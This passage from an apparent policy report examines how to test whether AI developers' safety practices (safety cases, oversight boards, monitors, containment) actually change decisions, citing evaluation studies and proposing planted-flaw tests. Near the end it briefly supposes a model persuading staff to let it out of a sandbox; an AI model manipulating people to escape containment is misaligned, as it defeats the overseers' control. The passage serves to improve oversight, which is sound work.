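A practice can also fail through paper compliance, when a company produces the right documents but they don't affect its decisions. Most signs of this are visible only inside the company, but outsiders can sometimes see it in a published framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no procedure connecting a breach to the decision to release a model.

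| Practice | Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Reviews change the wording but never a test or safeguard | Compare the first draft with the final version |
| Three lines of defense | The risk function withdraws its objections before they reach the board | Ask its staff what changed their minds |
| Oversight board | It approves every release without conditions | Count the questions that led to more work |
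| Near-miss reporting | Reports increase but the same faults return | Retest a sample of finished repairs |
| Safety-culture survey | The same answer is poor every year, and the response is always a training course | Ask staff what has changed since the last survey |

Each warning sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a board may approve every proposal because the risk function stops bad ones earlier. A warning sign is therefore a reason to run one of the tests above, not proof that the practice has failed.

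### Do AI developers check their controls?

There is little public evidence that frontier AI developers systematically test the safety practices they adopt. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations in a voluntary reporting scheme, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. That analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers organizations from many sectors that described their own practices, so it may not represent frontier developers well. But the update also cites research showing that even leading AI companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

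The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes part of the uncertainty to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Companies have disclosed far more incidents since the report came out in February. This makes such checks easier, but disclosing an incident doesn't show that the repair that followed worked.

The best measure of changed decisions comes from outside the companies. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluations of frontier models by governments, academics and independent testers between March 2023 and August 2026. In these evaluations, 179 findings pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems quietly or without crediting the evaluators, so the true rate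 of inaction is probably lower. A company could show whether it acted by publishing what it did about each finding.

Some checks now test safeguards directly instead of reviewing documents. OpenAI continually tests its containment, and its embedded assessors could also test the people involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every place where the company uses it. It also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors and benefits from demand for embedded evaluation, but the timing of the attack supports its point.

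### Are trials too slow?

*Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* describes the Norwegian trial of a second checklist, which ran for 29 months in three departments. At the recent pace of major releases, an AI developer could release eight models in that time, and the developer might learn little about the eighth from a result about the first. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the choice between acting early and waiting for results an evidence dilemma, because governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks.

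A company can measure how a practice works much sooner than it can gather accident counts. It can run a planted-flaw test in two weeks, compare staff reports with monitoring every quarter and finish a staggered start across eight teams in about four months. It can use the practice throughout these tests. The results should also stay relevant after a new model is released, because they concern whether people notice and fix problems, which a release doesn't immediately change.

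The objection is still partly right. Reviewers who are good at finding security flaws in a sandbox may miss the dangers of a model that can persuade staff to let it out, so the company has to repeat the tests with new kinds of flaws as its models improve. Process measures can also be misleading. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance with the surgical checklist, but outcomes stayed the same. The number of completed safety cases would be as easy to report and as uninformative. Finding a planted flaw or repairing a switched-off monitor is harder to fake and much closer to what staff would have to do to prevent an accident.
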